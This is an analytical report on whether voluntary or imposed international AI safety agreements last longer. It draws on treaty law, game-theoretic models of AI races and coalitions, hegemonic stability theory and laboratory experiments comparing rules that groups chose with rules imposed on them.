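# Do Voluntary or Imposed International AI Safety Agreements Last Longer?

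## What counts as voluntary, imposed and durable

An international AI safety agreement commits states to limit dangerous work on artificial intelligence, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use to train one model. States may accept such limits because they want them, because other states pay or press them to, or because stronger states leave them no choice. The question is which kind lasts longer, and which holds up better when a shift in power, a new government, a technical breakthrough or any other change makes leaving or cheating more attractive.

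Neither voluntary nor imposed agreements clearly last longer. The evidence from alliances, ceasefires, arms treaties and laboratory experiments is mixed. It is also indirect, because nobody has yet imposed an AI agreement on a major AI power.

The common expectation is that voluntary agreements last longer. *Pervasive Not Perverse* (Krasner 1997) argues that stability depends on whether states entered an agreement voluntarily, and that coercion rarely produces stable solutions over the long term. In this account, the weakness of coercion is that the coercer may not keep it up. The United States left Somalia after losing a dozen or so soldiers, and Soviet leaders eventually gave up using force in Eastern Europe. Krasner allows that outsiders who find local allies can do better. These examples illustrate the argument but are not a count of cases. The Soviet example could also support the opposite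 view, because Moscow's control had lasted some forty years, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the time span considered.

### From voluntary to imposed

"Voluntary" and "imposed" are the ends of a scale, and many real agreements fall between them. Four steps are enough for most purposes.

- A voluntary agreement is one that a state joins because it prefers membership to staying out, with no threat or punishment for refusing. The members of the European Union set up the European Court of Justice through treaties of this kind.
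- An induced agreement is one that a state joins for a reward, such as aid, trade or access to AI chips. A government that borrows from the International Monetary Fund accepts conditions on its own policies in return for the loan.
- A pressured agreement is one that a state formally consents to after others have made refusal costly. Ding (2026), in *Unequal Treaties Revisited*, gives the example of the trade deals that the United States announced with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Countries that matched US tariffs on Chinese goods would escape US restrictions on their own exports.
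- An imposed agreement is one whose terms a state must accept because of defeat, occupation, force or a binding order it did not agree to. Britain forced the Treaty of Nanking on China in 1842, after the first Opium War, and took Hong Kong under it.

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, gave an earlier list of four types of arrangement: conventions, contracts, coercion and imposition. Only conventions and contracts make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Each side's conduct depends on the other's only in contracts and coercion. A human rights accord is a convention, because a government that signs it promises to treat its citizens decently whatever its neighbours do. Most proposed limits on AI would be contracts, because each state would hold back only while its rivals did. Krasner's list does not separate treaties that a state wanted anyway from those it was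 paid to sign, a difference that matters for durability because the payments can stop.

A signature doesn't show which kind a case is, because all four kinds usually carry one. During the Cold War, Eastern European governments had full diplomatic recognition and were formally free to sign agreements, but the Soviet Union had shaped the institutions that signed them. An agreement's wording helps only a little. Ding notes that under the Malaysian deal, neither party may challenge certain of the other's border tax measures at the World Trade Organization. The matching clause in the Cambodian deal binds Cambodia but places almost no restraint on the United States. Such unequal duties hint at pressure, but a state might also accept them freely for a large enough reward.

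Telling a reward from a penalty requires a baseline, and the natural one is what the state would have had if the other parties had done nothing. If a country has never been able to buy advanced AI chips and a supplier offers them in exchange for a signature, the offer is an inducement. But if the supplier cut off a country that used to buy the chips freely, then offered to resume sales if it signed, the agreement is pressured, even though the terms of the offer are the same.

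### When others remove the alternative

Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, described a way of joining agreements that is hard to place on a scale from voluntary to imposed. Most theories of international cooperation assume that states join because membership improves on what they had before. Gruber argued that Mexico and Canada intensely disliked the North American Free Trade Agreement but joined it, without being coerced, because they did not want their neighbours to go ahead without them.

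In a hypothetical case, state C values a world with no agreement at 10. States A and B then form a bloc, and trade and investment shift towards it, which lowers the value to C of staying outside to 4. Joining on terms that A and B wrote is worth 6, so C joins even though nobody has threatened it. C would still prefer no agreement, but that option disappeared when A and B began to cooperate.

*Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance's review of the book in which Gruber developed the argument, *Ruling the World*, praised its insight into why states join but disputed its explanation for the growing number and strength of international institutions. Krasner and Gruber also disagree about labels, since Krasner counts unilateral moves that undermine a weaker state's bargaining position as coercion and Gruber does not. On the four-step scale, C's membership is voluntary, though grudging,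 if A and B would have formed the bloc whatever C did, and pressured if they shut C out to make refusal hurt. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened.

We can also predict from these numbers, though not show, that C will stay for as long as the bloc would continue without it. If A leaves and the bloc no longer attracts members, C's position outside rises back towards 10 and C has no reason to stay. Reluctant members may therefore seem committed for years and then leave together. A group of AI powers that shared chips and models only among themselves could put other countries in C's position without threatening any of them.

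### What treaty law says about coercion

International law has its own test of consent, but it rules out only the most coercive agreements. For most of history it had no such test, and a treaty signed under threat of force was as binding as any other. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who reasoned that if a loser's promises were not binding, the winner would have no reason to negotiate rather than destroy its enemy. The rule changed after the two world wars, when states outlawed war as a tool of policy.

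The modern rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was adopted in 1969 and has been in force since 1980. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* page lists 118 parties. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by acts or threats against the state's representative (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force against the state itself, in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Rasmussen notes that the International Court of Justice treats this rule as customary law, so it also applies to states outside the Convention.

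Article 52 is narrow. "Force" means armed force, and it must be unlawful, which excludes self-defence and action authorised by the UN Security Council. It must also have "procured" the treaty, so a war that merely happened at the same time is not enough. Najandimanesh (2026), in *Bombs for Bargains*, argues that the best test is whether unlawful force had a decisive influence on consent, even if there were other motives. If state A defeats state B in lawful self-defence and the two then make peace, the treaty stands, however weak B's bargaining position was. If A attacks B unlawfully and offers to stop only when B accepts particular terms, the treaty may be void. Najandimanesh, who teaches law in Tehran, applied the test to the talks between the United States and Iran that followed the American strikes and naval blockade of 2026. On this view, American threats to resume bombing if there was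 no deal could be evidence of coercion, but in July 2026 there was no final treaty to judge.

A coerced treaty does not become valid with time. Under Article 45, a state that goes along with a treaty once it knows the facts can lose the right to challenge it for error, fraud or changed circumstances, but not for coercion. A state could therefore obey a coerced treaty for thirty years and still have legal grounds to challenge it once the coercer weakened. Scholars dispute whether the Security Council can make such a treaty valid by endorsing it later. Rasmussen thinks it can, within limits, and cites the Council's approval in 2015 of the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine.

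An imposed agreement is not automatically void. Article 75 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves obligations that fall on an aggressor state as a result of measures taken in line with the UN Charter, even if that state does not consent to them.

Economic pressure largely falls outside these rules, and the drafters excluded it knowingly. Nineteen states proposed that "force" should include economic or political pressure. According to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), which contains the State Department's account of the conference, the sponsors withdrew the proposal after strong opposition from the United States and others. The delegates settled for the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' non-binding *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which "solemnly condemns" pressure in any form.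 Some cases remain borderline. For example, a Just Security article on the proposed minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine asked whether a state can taint a treaty by exploiting another state's unlawful war.

A treaty limiting AI would almost certainly be valid if a state signed it because a supplier had cut off its chips, but void if the state signed because a rival was unlawfully bombing its data centres. Most agreements signed under pressure are clearly valid, so legal validity is a poor guide to whether a state wanted an agreement.

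### The rules on leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a valid treaty as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

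Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. A breakthrough in AI would be unlikely to qualify, since anyone negotiating an AI treaty today expects breakthroughs. A government that wants the option of leaving after one would do better to write that option into the treaty.

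### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say that an agreement "worked" may mean that it is still in force, that its members have stayed, that they comply with its terms, or that the danger has fallen. This report uses "durability" to mean the first two. An agreement can be durable even if its members don't comply with it.

A durable agreement can do much less good than a short one. Suppose ten states agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Five years later the agreement is in force, nine of the ten are still members, and eight of the nine obey it. But the state that left and the state that cheats own three quarters of the world's advanced chips between them, and both train models far above the cap, so the danger has grown. Now suppose that two states with nearly all the chips agree to a three-year pause. Both keep to it, and researchers use the time to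 find a reliable way of controlling the models. The pause then ends on schedule, so it scores far lower on durability than the ten-state cap.

Each measure can also mislead when taken alone. An imposed agreement may keep all its members only because they cannot leave. High compliance may mean only that a treaty requires what its members were already doing, a point in the long dispute over whether treaties change behaviour. And the danger can rise or fall because of states that never joined.

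### Measuring how long agreements last

Researchers who study duration usually work with the hazard rate, the chance that an agreement ends in a given period, given that it has lasted until then. For year *t* the simplest estimate is

h(t) = agreements that end in year t ÷ agreements still in force when year t begins.

If 20 of 100 agreements end in the first year, the hazard that year is 20%. If 8 of the remaining 80 end in the second year, the hazard is 10%, and the share that survives both years is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The hazard can change from year to year, which an average lifetime doesn't show. For example, a dictated peace might have a hazard near zero while the victor's army is in the country and a high one after it leaves.

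Statisticians call an agreement censored if it is still in force when the data end. A treaty signed in 2020 and still in force at the end of 2026 has lasted at least six years, but its full lifespan is unknown. Recording it as having ended after six years makes agreements look shorter-lived than they are. Dropping it is often worse, because the longest-lived treaties are the most likely to still be in force. The usual methods include the treaty for the years it was observed, without assigning it an end date. Most existing AI agreements are recent enough that they would be censored in a dataset.

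A selection effect is harder to correct. It arises when states that join an agreement already differ from those that do not, and the results of those differences are mistaken for effects of joining. States tend to volunteer for limits that suit them, so voluntary agreements can look durable even if volunteering does nothing to make them last. Powerful states tend to impose terms on enemies, often just after a war, so imposed agreements can look fragile even if imposition helps. Imposed agreements may instead look misleadingly durable if powerful states impose terms only where they expect little resistance. Comparing states that were alike beforehand reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the data do not record some of the differences that matter, such as how badly a government wanted the agreement.

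## Theory: when consent holds an agreement together and when force does

No world government punishes states that break treaties, so an agreement lasts only while each member expects to do better by keeping it than by cheating. A member may expect this because it values what the agreement provides or because it fears punishment from other states. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show how strong the incentive to cheat must be before each motive is no longer enough.

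### A willing state and a reluctant one

Suppose two states agree not to race to build dangerous AI. Each year, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and an open race is worth 1, in arbitrary units. A state that cheats while its rival holds back gets a larger payoff, *t*, but only once, because the rival then finds out and both race for ever.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the state cares about later years. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to next year relative to this one, so that with δ = 0.9 a payoff next year counts for nine tenths of the same payoff now. Restraint for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *t* now plus δ/(1 − δ) from the race that follows. Restraint therefore holds if

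3 ≥ t(1 − δ) + δ.

If *t* is 5, δ must be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, restraint holds for any *t* up to 21. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The only penalty for cheating is that the rival stops holding back too.

A technical breakthrough that raised *t* from 5 to 25 would end this agreement. A change in a government's views could also end it. A new government that cares less about the dangers of AI might value a year of restraint at less than 3, and with *t* at 5 and δ at 0.9, it will cheat once that value falls below 1.4. A leader who expects the race to end within a year or two may also put little weight on what comes later, which lowers δ.

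Now take a reluctant state, which gets only 0.5 from a year of restraint, perhaps because the terms preserve its rival's lead. The threat of a race does not deter this state, since it would rather race anyway. It stays only if an enforcer, meaning a state or group that punishes cheating, makes leaving worse. Let *q* be the chance of punishment in each year after the state cheats, and *F* the size of the loss. Restraint then holds if

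0.5 ≥ t(1 − δ) + δ(1 − qF).

With *t* = 5 and δ = 0.9, the expected penalty *qF* must be at least 1. If *F* is 2, the enforcer has to punish at least half the time. If the reluctant state comes to believe that *q* is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the expected penalty drops to 0.8 and the agreement ends. An election in the enforcing country could cause that, even if AI technology had not changed.

Penalties strengthen voluntary agreements too. Adding the same expected penalty of 1 to the willing state's case raises its breaking point from *t* = 21 to *t* = 30. The same sum for other penalties, still with δ = 0.9, gives:

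| Expected penalty per year after cheating | Willing state cheats once *t* exceeds | Reluctant state cheats once *t* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | It cheats at any prize |
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 39 | 14 |
| 3 | 48 | 23 |

A voluntary agreement with no enforcer fails when the gain from cheating grows or the members stop valuing restraint. An imposed agreement can also fail when the gain grows, unless the enforcer raises the penalty to match, and it can fail even when the gain stays the same if the enforcer weakens. For any given penalty, a willing state is harder to tempt than a reluctant one. But a reluctant state that expects a penalty of 3 holds out slightly longer than a willing state that expects none, so in theory, whether consent or force lasts longer depends on how strong and steady the enforcer is.

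The example assumes that the rival discovers cheating after one year. If discovery took two years, the cheater would collect the prize twice, and a prize of 5 would be worth 9.5 at δ = 0.9. The example also assumes that threatening a willing state does not make it value the agreement less, which experiments can test.

### When the enforcer declines

In *Regime dynamics*, the political scientist Oran Young (1982) drew a similar distinction between consent and force. He sorted international regimes, the rules and practices through which states manage an issue, by how they arise. Spontaneous orders grow out of many uncoordinated decisions, as customs do. States create negotiated orders by bargaining and explicit agreement. Dominant powers establish imposed orders, with or without the consent of weaker states. In this scheme, a voluntary or induced agreement is a negotiated order, while a pressured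 agreement has features of both negotiated and imposed orders.

Young also named three pressures that change existing regimes: internal contradictions, shifts in the underlying structure of power, and outside forces. A power shift is most dangerous to an imposed order because it can remove the enforcer. The order may still survive for a while. Young referred to a habit of obedience, and a state that obeys out of habit may be slow to test whether *q* has fallen. Young left the question of when each pressure prevails to later research.

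Hegemonic stability theory makes the stronger claim that strong international rules need one dominant state, a hegemon, and collapse when power spreads to others. The economist Charles Kindleberger introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why the world economy had been open and stable at some times and not at others. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) made the early objection that the theory does not explain why regimes often change long after power has shifted. The delay may be due to habit, or members may have come to value the rules for their own sake. In the second case, an agreement that began under pressure has become closer to a voluntary one.

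*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a mathematical model of trade. In the model, each country has preferred policies, such as its product standards or form of government, but can trade more with countries that have similar policies. If a hegemon is large enough, it is worthwhile for every other country to adopt its policies. Countries with very different preferences may lose from this but join anyway, because staying out is worse once everyone else has joined. Gruber described Mexico and Canada as being in much the same position.

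The model becomes more relevant to imposed agreements when the hegemon can threaten to stop trading with any country that does not adopt its policies, or that trades with a country that does not. In the model, only mid-sized hegemons coerce others this way. A small hegemon would gain little from the threat because few countries would follow it, and a very large one doesn't need to make it.

Broner and colleagues worked through an example in which a rising power belongs to the bloc of an incumbent with opposite preferences. While the rising power is small, it goes along with the incumbent's policies. As it grows, leaving becomes tempting, and the incumbent begins to threaten punishment. For a time the threat holds the bloc together. Eventually the rising power is large enough to attract a bloc of its own, and it leaves despite the threat. The incumbent is as ready to punish as before (*q*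 has not fallen), but the punishment hurts less (*F* has). A coerced agreement can therefore look stable until shortly before it breaks. A rising power with preferences similar to the incumbent's has no such reason to leave. On this account, the growth of the United States in the nineteenth century did not damage the British-led trading order because the two countries wanted similar things.

To compare the theory with history, Broner and colleagues assembled a database of 76,849 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. They counted a country as a hegemon if it held more than 10% of world power, on an index that covers military, economic, technological and diplomatic strength. Hegemons' share of each decade's new treaties was about 5 percentage points higher than their economic weight and population would suggest, and the single most powerful state's share was about 8 points higher. These gaps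 are large, because even the biggest powers sign only 10% to 25% of the treaties in a decade.

The treaty data support the claim that powerful states get others to sign treaties, although the link is a correlation. They are weak evidence about durability because Broner and colleagues counted signatures and did not measure how long each treaty lasted or whether the weaker party wanted it. They found that many countries began to sign more treaties with China than with the United States between the 1990s and the 2010s, but a country can do that without leaving any existing treaty. Alliances are a better test of how power shifts affect existing commitments because researchers have recorded when alliances ended.

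### Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small or shallow

If there is no hegemon, the members have to hold each other to the agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two models to study how many states can do this when no third party can enforce the treaty. In one, states choose whether to join. The other is a repeated game like the one above, but it allows only punishments that the members would not later want to renegotiate. This rules out a threat to race forever, which is hard to believe because, after one state has cheated, both would gain by forgiving it and going back to restraint. In both models, agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

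Suppose there are 100 states, and each state that holds back loses 2.5 but makes every state, including itself, better off by 1. No state would hold back alone. If three agree to hold back, each gains 3 and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then each gain only 2, lose 2.5 and stop holding back too. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it already gains 3 without holding back and would net only 1.5 as a member. The agreement therefore stops at three states, although each state would net 97.5 if all 100 took part.

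If the cost of restraint rises to 95.5, the agreement is not worth having until 96 states have joined. It therefore has 96 members, but even full participation would net each state only 4.5. Large coalitions form in this game when there is little to gain from them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a game of this general type to prove that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. The maximum depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

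This result concerns who joins more than how long agreements last. The three-state coalition in the example is quite sturdy because each member knows that the agreement would collapse if it left. States can attract more members by asking less of each, but then the agreement achieves less. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes Barrett's prediction as a choice between many signatories that promise very little and a few that promise a lot, and says that climate negotiations have repeatedly confirmed it.

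The result is less general than it sounds, because the consensus about small coalitions came from examples with particular mathematical forms, as Karp and Simon noted in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012). A small coalition could also do more about AI than about climate change, since two or three states that owned most of the world's advanced chips could achieve a lot on their own. But states outside an AI treaty could do more than benefit from others' restraint, as states outside a climate treaty do. They could use the time to catch up, which would make the members less willing to stay.

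### When the shorter agreement is the better one

*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) adds time to the choice between a treaty with few members and one with modest promises. In its model, identical countries can contribute to building up something that benefits all of them, such as protection against climate change, and can freely join or leave the treaty at any moment. The treaty sets how much weight each member must give to the other members' interests when deciding what to contribute, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, would have a weight near 1, and the Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own targets, would have a much lower one.

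When members give little weight to one another's benefits, membership is less demanding, so more countries join. The agreement also ends sooner. The model has a final date, and as it approaches, members have less time to enjoy the benefits of each contribution, so these members stop contributing earlier. Colombo and colleagues concluded that broad, shallow, short-lived agreements produce more total welfare while in force than narrow, deep, long-lived ones.

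Their numerical example has 120 countries and ends at time 10. Their formula for membership implies that an agreement with a weight of 0.2 starts with 6 members, has 12 at time 5 and reaches 60 at time 9. One with a weight of 0.8 starts with 3, has 4 at time 5 and only 16 at time 9. The first agreement ends at time 9.50 and the second at 9.87. So the "short-lived" agreement lasts about 4% less time, and its much larger membership easily makes up for that.

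The comparison is a useful warning against treating durability as the goal, but it is little help in judging how agreements hold up under strain, because nothing unexpected happens in the model. Agreements end because the final date is near, and without a final date neither kind ends. Which kind leaves the world better off after it expires depends on the numbers chosen. Colombo and colleagues compared the model with six real treaties and found that membership grew over time in all of them, as the model predicts. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, went from 5 ratifications to 192. But they classified the treaties as deep or shallow themselves, and growth in membership does not test the model's prediction about duration.

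Long agreements fare better in other models of changing coalitions. Colombo and colleagues describe one by Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in which countries agree on emission cuts but cannot write their investments in green technology into the treaty. Countries invest little if they expect the treaty to expire soon, so they have a reason to want a long one, and large, long-lived agreements can result. In another, by Karp and Sakamoto (2021), countries soon abandon small coalitions but never large ones, provided they care enough about the future. Whether broad agreements last depends on what the treaty covers and how patient its members are.

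### Two models of restraint between AI rivals

Whether consent can hold an agreement together also depends on the kind of problem the states face. In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett (2016) argued that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. In a coordination problem, each state wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs, so it gains nothing by cheating.

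Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that AI restraint could be a problem of this kind. They opposed the view that powerful states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. On that view, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

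Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum changed three of the four numbers. They lowered the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophes more likely, including war and loss of control over AI. They lowered the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader might not gain lasting dominance if rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperating states can also work together on safety. A state now does best by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

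In a stag hunt, a voluntary agreement can hold without an enforcer, but a race can also persist, because neither state wants to be the only one to stop. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each state, so we can't use them to work out how sure a state must be that its rival will cooperate. They also assume Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view of states' interests. A government that expects the first state with AGI to dominate the world permanently would still prefer to race alone, and for it the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

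They were less sure about restraint that depends on force. One proposal for deterrence would have states threaten to disable any rival's project to build superintelligent AI, through sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought this might slow a race but would probably not last. Better algorithms would eventually let developers build dangerous systems without the large data centres that make easy targets, and better security would protect those that remained. In the worked example, *q* would fall as the technology advanced, and the prize for cheating might well rise at the same time.

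Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put numbers on the choice to stay or cheat. In their model, two states have an agreement, and if one secretly breaks it, the other finds out and both race. Continued restraint is worth 1, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1,

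where *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win if there is no catastrophe.

If the value of winning (*W*) is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe (*d*) is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie considered this achievable, because fast detection would let the other side respond before the cheater had built much of a lead. They acknowledged that the result is sensitive to *W*. If *W* is 2, the limit on *p* falls to 0.56, and *d* would have to be about a third to bring the limit back to roughly 0.75. If *d* is high enough (above a third when *W* is 1.5), no head start makes cheating worthwhile.

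The 10% figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie reasoned that the danger would be greater in an uncontrolled race. But a government bases its decision on its own estimate, and if it puts the risk near zero, the limit on *p* falls to 0.67 even when winning is worth only 1.5.

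Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. Aarne and Petrie conceded that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit of 0.74 would drop to 0.61.

A state that is far ahead has less reason to join an agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it prefers an agreement only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The state that is behind could offer concessions to make joining worthwhile. The agreement would then be induced, and the leader might reconsider if the concessions stopped.

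Aarne and Petrie also compared two ways of using special hardware in AI chips to uphold an agreement. The hardware could let states verify what the chips were doing, or it could block forbidden uses outright. Blocking would prevent either state from breaking the rules at will. But if one state secretly found a way around the block, its rival's chips would stay locked while it raced ahead, which raises *p*. Under verification alone, the rival could start racing as soon as it detected the violation. Aarne and Petrie judged that verification would probably make the agreement more stable, unless a few hours of unrestricted computing could give the cheater a decisive advantage. If a verification agreement did fail, however, both sides would already have large numbers of unrestricted chips, and the race that followed could be extremely fast.

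## Laboratory experiments on chosen and imposed rules

In the game models above, two states with the same interests and penalties behave alike whether they wrote the rule or had it forced on them. Experimenters can test this by letting some groups vote for a rule and imposing the same rule on others. Only experiments randomly assign who gets to choose, so selection effects are easier to remove from them than from the record of real treaties.

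Many experiments have found that people cooperate more under a rule they chose than under an imposed one. Most of the increase comes from people who already wanted the rule. The one experiment that tested people who inherited a chosen rule found no such increase among them.

### A fine chosen by vote or imposed by computer

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tried to separate the effect of choosing a rule from differences between the people who choose it and those who do not. They recruited 276 students at Brown University and divided them into groups of four. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, each round with a randomly drawn member of their group. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Cooperation fell from 32% in the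 first round to 7% in the tenth.

The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 points for mutual cooperation. This turned the game into a stag hunt in which a player had to be about 94% sure that the partner would cooperate before cooperating had the higher expected earnings. In all, 147 students voted for the fine and 129 against.

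Next, the computer randomly chose whether to count each group's votes. If it did, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it didn't, it randomly chose whether the fine would apply. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether there was a fine, but not exactly how the others had voted. They then played ten more rounds.

Groups that vote for a fine contain more people inclined to cooperate, so simply comparing groups would have been misleading. Supporters of the fine made up 76% of the students in groups that chose it, but only 52% in groups that had it imposed. Dal Bó and colleagues knew how every student had voted, even when the computer ignored the vote, so they could compare students who had voted the same way. Among those students, only luck determined whether a fine came from the group or from the computer.

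These are the shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote:

| | Fine, chosen by vote | Fine, imposed by computer | No fine, decided by vote | No fine, decided by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All players | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

In the first round, supporters of the fine cooperated much more when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Opponents cooperated equally in both cases. The gap between supporters and opponents was therefore wider under a chosen fine (41 points) than under an imposed one (16 points). Opponents later cooperated more under a chosen fine too, by roughly 27 to 35 points in the third to sixth rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters. This increase then faded.

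Most of the benefit, though, came from having a fine. In groups whose votes counted, cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher with the fine than without it. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it and 4 to selection, so an imposed fine would have produced roughly two thirds of the improvement.

When a vote succeeds, members also learn that others want to cooperate, which might explain why chosen rules work better. To check, Dal Bó and colleagues repeated the experiment with 148 new students and told them whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. Supporters who knew this, but had the fine imposed on them, cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below 82%. By this measure, the information explained about a fifth of the gap.

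Two other results make the finding less secure. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared whole groups that had split two against two, cooperation over the last ten rounds was 52% with a chosen fine and 44% with an imposed one. That difference could easily be due to chance, because only 11 such groups had a fine. The effect also depended on the students' mathematical ability. Among supporters with lower scores on a maths admissions test, 86% cooperated under a chosen fine and 38% under an imposed one. Among those with higher scores, the figures were 77% and 76%. The subgroups are small, but if the pattern is real, the effect may be weak among people who analyse the payoffs carefully, as a government's advisers presumably would.

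### Weak penalties and chosen rewards

An AI treaty may have penalties too weak to make cheating unprofitable. Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied such penalties with a public goods game. Each of three players received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common fund. Every point in the fund paid half a point to each player, so contributing a point benefited the group but left the contributor half a point worse off. Anyone who contributed fewer than 20 points paid a fine of 4. Compared with contributing everything, keeping all 20 points left a player 10 points better off before the fine and 6 points better off after it.

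Tyran and Feld found that the weak fine did not achieve compliance when they imposed it, but compliance was much better when groups chose it. Average contributions were 64% of the maximum under a chosen fine and 38% under an imposed one, according to *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, 2013), which reports a similar experiment in China. Some of this gap may be due to selection, because groups that chose the fine may already have been more cooperative.

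Tyran and Feld argued that a vote for the fine leads people to expect cooperation, and that people tend to comply when they expect many others to. Dal Bó and colleagues found that what a vote reveals about others played only a small role. This disagreement matters for treaty design because, if choosing a rule works by reassuring people about each other, good verification could provide the same reassurance under an imposed rule. But verification cannot replace consent if people comply because the rule is their own.

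In *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008) let some players choose between rewards and punishments. They divided 440 students at the University of Innsbruck into groups of four, which played a similar game for ten periods. After seeing what everyone had contributed, members of some groups could spend one point to punish another member, while members of other groups could spend one point to reward another member. Each punishment took either one or three points from the recipient, and each reward added either one or three. The researchers imposed one of these arrangements, or neither, on 50 groups. The other 60 groups could choose, and members who paid a small fee to vote had to keep voting until they agreed unanimously.

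When the experimenters imposed the arrangement, average contributions were 6.5 points out of 20 with neither rewards nor punishments, 11.2 with strong rewards and 12.1 with strong punishments. Weak rewards and weak punishments made no reliable difference. Groups that chose an arrangement contributed considerably more than groups that had the same one imposed on them, although selection may again explain part of the gap.

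When rewards and punishments were strong, groups almost always chose rewards and very rarely chose punishments. This was sensible. In the imposed groups, strong punishments nearly doubled contributions but hardly raised earnings, because punishing was expensive for everyone. Average earnings were 23.9 points per period with neither rewards nor punishments, 24.8 with strong punishments and 29.4 with strong rewards.

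The result is encouraging for induced agreements, but the strong rewards were unrealistically generous, since each one took one point from the giver and gave the recipient three. When one state pays another to comply, the money is worth about the same to both. Sharing safety research or access to AI models might come closer to the experiment, since the recipient can gain far more than the giver loses.

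These votes also suggest that people are reluctant to choose strong enforcement. Nearly half of the students in the Brown experiment voted against a fine that could have raised everyone's earnings. In the theoretical example of two AI rivals, a penalty made even a willing state harder to tempt into breaking the agreement, so a voluntary agreement without penalties withstands less strain.

### Whether the advantage lasts

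The advantage of a chosen rule seems to persist beyond the first few rounds. Among supporters of the fine in the Brown experiment, the estimated effect of having chosen it was 24 percentage points in the first round after the vote and 26 points in the tenth. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviewed the experiments on this question and reported that the advantage was stable or growing in most of those with repeated votes. But these experiments last an hour or two, far less than the years a treaty has to last.

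In a 2016 experiment by Marcin, Robalo and Tausch, described in *Inherited Institutions* (Langenbach and Tausch, 2017), an outside player could punish people who contributed too little. Groups that elected this enforcer cooperated more at first. But elected enforcers punished significantly less than appointed ones, and the groups with appointed enforcers eventually cooperated more. An AI inspectorate whose leaders depend on the votes of the states they inspect could have the same weakness.

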